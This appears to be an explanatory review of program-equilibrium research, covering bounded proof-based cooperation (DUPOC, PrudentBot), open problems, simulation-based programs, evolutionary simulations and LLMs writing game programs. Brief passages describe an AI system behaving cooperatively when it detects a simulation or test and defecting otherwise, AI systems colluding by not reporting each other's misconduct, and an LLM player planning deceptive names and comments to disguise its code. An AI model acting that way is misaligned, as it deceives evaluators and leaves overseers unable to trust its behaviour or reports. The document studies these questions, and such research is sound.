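DUPOC cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw in FairBot, DUPOC's unlimited counterpart. They argue that many things behave like CooperateBot in a suitably described Prisoner's Dilemma. Their example is a cold virus that "chooses" not to make its host sicker, which people don't feel obliged to repay by infecting their friends.

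Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The unlimited PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, which fails the second test, but cooperates with FairBot and itself. It also cannot be exploited.

The test against a third program is essential. FairBot provably cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with it, so a program that considers only proofs about how its opponent treats *it* cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that if such a program provably cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

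The second test also needs a stronger proof system. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and finds none. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that an unlimited search fails without assuming its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs the second test in Peano Arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. If it used plain Peano Arithmetic for both tests, it would no longer cooperate with itself.

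In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) expected the other agents of this family to have versions with limited budgets. Open Problem 9 is whether PrudentBot has one. A program that runs both of PrudentBot's tests with budget k is easy to write, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* counts this as a solution. The program defects against CooperateBot, as intended, but it is unknown whether it also cooperates where the original PrudentBot does.

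To cooperate with DUPOC, the limited PrudentBot must prove within k symbols that DUPOC defects against DefectBot. DUPOC defects because its own k-symbol proof search fails, which brings back the bounded consistency problem. The same problem arises when PrudentBot plays itself or CIMCIC.

If the necessary proofs fit within its budget, PrudentBot cooperates with all three. Otherwise, it defects against all fourteen programs for which the researchers worked out its moves, including itself. It would still do better than DefectBot against CUPOD, which cooperates with PrudentBot but defects against DefectBot. But two copies of PrudentBot would defect against each other, whereas two DUPOCs cooperate. The construction therefore answers the literal question Critch and colleagues asked, but it does not yet show that PrudentBot keeps its advantages under a limited budget.

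Giving the second test a much larger budget might help, because polynomial-length proofs of Con(n) exist. But when two such PrudentBots play each other, each would also have to prove, within its smaller first budget, that the other's longer search succeeds.

### A third, more harmful action

Open Problem 10 adds a third action to the Prisoner's Dilemma, E for "encroach", which is more tempting than defection and does more harm to the other player. Critch and colleagues use these payoffs:

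| | Other plays C | Other plays D | Other plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **Play D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Play E** | 4, −2 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Mutual defection is now a worthwhile fallback, since mutual encroachment gives both players 0. The problem is to write a program, CDEBot, that tries for mutual cooperation first, then for mutual defection, and encroaches only if it can prove neither. It should cooperate with DUPOC and reach mutual defection with EUPOD, which encroaches unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

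The difficulty is that CDEBot runs its second search only if the first one fails. EUPOD never plays C, so CDEBot's first search, for a proof of mutual cooperation, will fail against it. But to prove that CDEBot will defect, EUPOD must first prove that this search fails, and such proofs may not fit within the budget. Critch and colleagues thought that building CDEBot might be possible with existing methods or might require new theory. The 2026 formalization covers only games between programs with two actions, C and D, and does not solve this problem.

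## What stands between the theorem and cooperation among real AI systems?

DUPOC as written is far too slow to run. It tries every string of up to k characters, and with an alphabet of 100 characters there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 50. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies program equilibria, objected in 2019 that the search takes time exponential in the length of the proof, which could rule the method out in practice.

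Critch and colleagues reply that their theorem does not depend on the order in which DUPOC tries the strings. If both programs first try the string that proves they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second.

Trying a likely proof first works when the partners' programs are written so that the right proof is known in advance. But a differently written opponent may need a different proof, which the program then has to search for. A better search order also doesn't help when no proof exists. Against DefectBot, DUPOC still has to try every string before it defects.

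A designer could add a time limit, and the program would remain unexploitable because it would still cooperate only after finding a proof. But the bounded Löb theorem requires a program that cooperates *whenever* a proof of at most k characters exists, and a program that gives up early could miss one. So could a program that skips unpromising strings, as real proof software does. Critch and colleagues expect their results to carry over to such searches but do not prove it.

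Their Open Problem 4 is to write a DUPOC, in a language with built-in proof checking such as HOL or Coq, that cooperates with itself on an ordinary home computer. They conjecture that this is possible. They also ask how much the two programs' implementations can differ before the proof search no longer finishes. This second question matters more, because DUPOC's main advantage over a program that cooperates only with exact copies is that it tolerates differences.

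The Lean proofs in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* do not answer this, because they establish what the programs do without running the searches, which the researchers call computationally impractical. In effect, Lean verifies that a short enough proof exists in the programs' own system, but it does not write out that proof, which DUPOC needs.

No one knows what budget to give the program either, because no one has computed the theorem's threshold. Open Problems 7 and 8 address this. Problem 7 asks for a version of the underlying logic that tracks how long each proof must be, and Problem 8 asks for a program in the language Haskell that uses it to report the proof length each search needs. Barasz and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that works out matches between agents with unlimited proof searches, quickly enough for tournaments among dozens of them.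 The 2026 work lists no progress on Problems 4, 7 or 8. Its polynomial bound on the cost of checking a proof is the kind of result Problem 7 calls for, but covers only one step of the argument.

### Running the opponent instead

Oesterheld's alternative is a program that simulates its opponent. With a small probability, say 10%, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it runs the opponent's code and copies the resulting move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually ends when one program cooperates unconditionally, after ten programs on average. Each earlier program in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate.

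This also makes the program slightly exploitable. With the payoffs used earlier, DefectBot gets 3 from it one time in ten and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2. That is still less than the 2 DefectBot would get by cooperating.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls simulation more practical than proofs. Proving anything about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible, but one can still run the network and see what it does.

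With three players, the simple version may never finish running, because a program that simulates both opponents starts almost two new simulations on average, and each of those starts almost two more. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer fix this by giving every program a stream of random numbers as an input. The program uses the stream to pick how many levels deep its simulations may go, then runs the others on a shortened version of the same stream, so they pick a smaller depth. This process then ends with probability 1. Its expected running time is still infinite when the chance of stopping at each level is small, because the programs repeat the same simulations. If they store the results, the expected time is finite and grows only polynomially as that chance shrinks.

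When all players share the random stream, these simulation-based programs can support any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than it could secure against hostile opponents. Without shared randomness, they cannot always do so. In one example, three pirates would each get 10 gold pieces by cooperating, but no equilibrium of simulation-based programs achieves this reliably. A pirate can defect at random, and the others cannot coordinate their punishment well enough because their random numbers are independent. The two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here does not have this problem.

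To cooperate through simulation, a player needs a copy of the opponent that it can run on inputs of its choice, and the opponent must not be able to tell a simulation from the real game. The programs in Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's construction cannot tell them apart, but an AI system that can could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

### Reasoners that do not search for formal proofs

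Critch and colleagues also ask whether their results need formal proofs at all, or could apply to systems that form beliefs in other ways, such as through machine learning. They identify what the argument requires:

- The reasoner can represent numbers and computable functions, and can use abbreviations.
- It has a process for deriving beliefs from other beliefs.
- It can represent those derivations and refer to what they cost in time or space.

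They regard these capacities as features of general intelligence, since a reasoner that lacks any one of them would become more powerful by gaining it. So they see some reason to expect highly general AI systems to behave as the theorems predict.

A system can understand Löb's theorem and still not act on it. For Critch's theorem to apply, the system must also cooperate reliably once it has derived that its opponent will, and this reliability must be provable. DUPOC is unexploitable only because its proof system proves nothing false. A system that sometimes draws false conclusions about its opponent can cooperate with a defector.

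Critch and colleagues show that the moves can be probabilistic. Their probabilistic DUPOC searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q. It cooperates with probability q if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. The bounded Löb theorem applies as before, with "cooperates with probability at least q" as the statement to prove. For large k and q of at least 0.5, the probability that two copies both cooperate is at least 2q − 1.

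For example, if q = 0.95, each program defects at most 5% of the time. The probability that one or both defect is therefore at most 10%, so both cooperate at least 90% of the time. If their random choices are independent, this minimum rises to 0.95², or about 90.3%.

Only the programs' actions are uncertain here. The programs still reason with ordinary proofs, and a proof about a probability is as certain as any other. Critch and colleagues suggest that the result might extend to institutions or software that see each other imperfectly, but their theorem assumes that each program reads the other's full source code.

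### What a population of programs evolves into

DUPOC rewards opponents whose cooperation is easy to verify, so its presence should encourage others to cooperate in plain, readable code. Open Problem 2 is to find the conditions under which a population containing DUPOCs will evolve until every program in it is G-fair.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* reports simulations with eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and four that simulate their opponents. One of these four, TitForTatBot, runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. Programs scored 2 each if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 3 and the other lost 1. The simulations started from 1,000 randomly drawn populations, and a program's share grew whenever it scored above the population's average.

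All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every one, with a share of at least 15%, and in 955 of them it coexisted with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. These three programs cooperate with one another, so they earn the same. They are not equally robust, though, because DefectBot can invade a population of CooperateBots, while none of the eight programs earns more against DUPOC than DUPOC does.

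This is evidence that DUPOC can help cooperation spread, but it does not solve Open Problem 2. TitForTatBot survived in 985 of the populations, and it is not G-fair. It would defect against an opponent that cooperated only with TitForTatBot, however easy that cooperation was to prove, because it would find that the opponent defects against CooperateBot.

The simulations also deduct nothing from DUPOC's payoff for its proof searches. With even a small deduction, CooperateBot would get a higher payoff than DUPOC in a fully cooperative population and could gradually replace it. DefectBot could then spread by exploiting CooperateBot.

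The choice of programs made some difference. With CupodTrollBot and a counterpart that defects only against DUPOC added, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. Two of the original matches also depend on the bounded consistency problem, and the main results assume that DUPOC fails to find the proofs it needs in them. If it finds them, 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended.

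### When programs see only part of each other

Real AI systems rarely have full access to each other. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) adds a difficulty specific to neural networks. When two networks read each other, at least one must take an input at least as large as itself, but most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. The researchers knew of no project that had trained general-purpose networks to play games while reading each other.

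"Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium" shows that programs can cooperate with much less information than each other's code. In its game, each program sees only a number measuring how different the two programs are. Suppose each program cooperates if this number is below a threshold its designer chose, and the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate. If one designer lowers their threshold to 0.75, their program defects half the time, but the opponent also defects a quarter of the time because of the gap. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 4 for exploiting a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, that designer's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.75.

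Learning to cooperate in this way is harder. In experiments with a more complex game, networks that started from random settings and took turns adapting to each other generally ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation only after the researchers trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* tests partial information with the same eight programs. Each program is now given a probability for each of the eight being its opponent. It cooperates if the candidates it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, called its caution. DUPOC can now be exploited, because its actual opponent may not be one of the candidates it expects to cooperate.

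The researchers used two kinds of signal. One makes programs hard to tell apart if they behave alike, and the other does so if their source code looks alike. Transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution | Signal based on behaviour | Signal based on source code |
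|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them none did, and nearly all ended in mutual defection.

The low thresholds at caution 0.5 depend heavily on the choice of programs. DUPOC would cooperate with three of the eight, so even with no information it gives these a total probability of 37.5%, and a weak signal can raise that to 50%. In a population with more defectors, it would need more information. The thresholds also depend on the assumption that DUPOC's searches fail in the two unsettled matches. If they succeed, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but some cautious populations also cooperate fully at low transparency and not at levels in between, so there is no single threshold.

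The content of the signal matters as well as the amount of information it carries. The same work proves that transparency makes no difference to the equilibrium outcomes if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move. Unless players randomise over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Testing an AI system on a fixed set of inputs has the same weakness if the system can recognise the tests and behave differently elsewhere.

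Cooperation between AI systems can also be collusion against people, for instance when two systems that are supposed to report each other's misconduct both keep quiet.

### Language models that write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write programs for games between programs that read each other's code. They first showed twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct when the researchers hid the strategies' names and 84% when they replaced nearly every name in the code with a random string.

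Current models would probably score higher. But a reader who is wrong about one program in six may mistake a defector for a cooperator, which DUPOC never does.

In the main experiment, the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs for both players. Each of the ten runs had ten stages, and in each stage the programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or ten moves of the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players can hurt each other by collecting coins of the other's colour. Each program received its opponent's source code as input, and between stages the model received the opponent's previous program and could write a new one for its own player. Some players were told only to maximise their score, others to do so cooperatively, and others to use deception where it helped.

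The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. This familiar kind of cooperation depends on repetition, so we can learn little from it about one-shot games, which have no last move to copy.

The researchers then used the average scores to simulate evolution among the three kinds of player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive kind could take over a population and remain stable. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers displaced both.

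In a smaller experiment that came closer to the exact-copy program, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with opponents whose code resembles their own. Two instances wrote their programs separately, without agreeing on a text. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, 85.5% of moves were cooperative. The prompt also suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback, so similar code may not explain all the cooperation.

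None of the programs that the study describes searched for proofs. The instructions forbade import statements, so a program could not load an existing proof checker. The researchers did no formal verification either. The study shows that language models can play games in which programs read each other's code, but it doesn't test Critch's method.

One player with deceptive instructions planned to use misleading names and comments to make a program that predicted its opponent's next move look like a simple, harmless rule. The disguise might fool a reader, but a proof would still be useful because it depends only on what the code computes.

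### Human institutions

Critch and colleagues intend their results to apply to human institutions as well as software. Their "cooperative affidavit", a signed prediction that two institutions will cooperate, is circular, but so is the statement that two DUPOCs prove about each other. Most of the effort comes before the signing, when the institutions adopt their policies and inspect each other.

They also advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to consider becoming DUPOC-like first. Two institutions may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. If each would defect once it could predict the other's betrayal, becoming more open may lead both to defect, as two CUPODs do.

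This advice helps the institution that follows it but can hurt a partner that still uses CUPOD, because DUPOC exploits CUPOD in the setting where the outcome is known. Two institutions that want to keep cooperating would need to change their policies together.

Critch and colleagues connect this kind of cooperation to research on self-fulfilling prophecies. The logician Raymond Smullyan described a cure that works only if the patient believes in it, and used Löb's theorem to argue that it is bound to work. Economists have described currency crises that happen because investors expect them. Models of such events usually involve repeated interaction, or assume that the players know each other's strategies without explaining how. Programs can learn each other's strategies by reading each other's code, and they need only one round. It is unclear whether real crises work this way. Critch and colleagues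 quote the economist Paul Krugman, who found the evidence from the 1990s weaker than some researchers had argued, because it is very hard to tell a self-fulfilling crisis from one that would have happened anyway.

It is also unclear why rivals would let each other inspect them. Critch and colleagues answer that players in a one-shot game already need to predict each other's choices correctly to reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing only their own. Whatever communication makes those predictions possible could also reveal the players' policies. But this argument is weakest for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is better whatever the other player does, so two players can reach the equilibrium while knowing nothing about each other.

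The analogy is weakest in the step from policy to action. A program's code determines its move, but an institution's staff can ignore its policy, and its leaders can change the policy after the inspectors have left. The affidavit states that each institution will cooperate once it concludes that the other will, but no theorem can establish that about people. Inspection records are also evidence rather than proof, so an institution that relies on them can be wrong about its partner and lose by cooperating.
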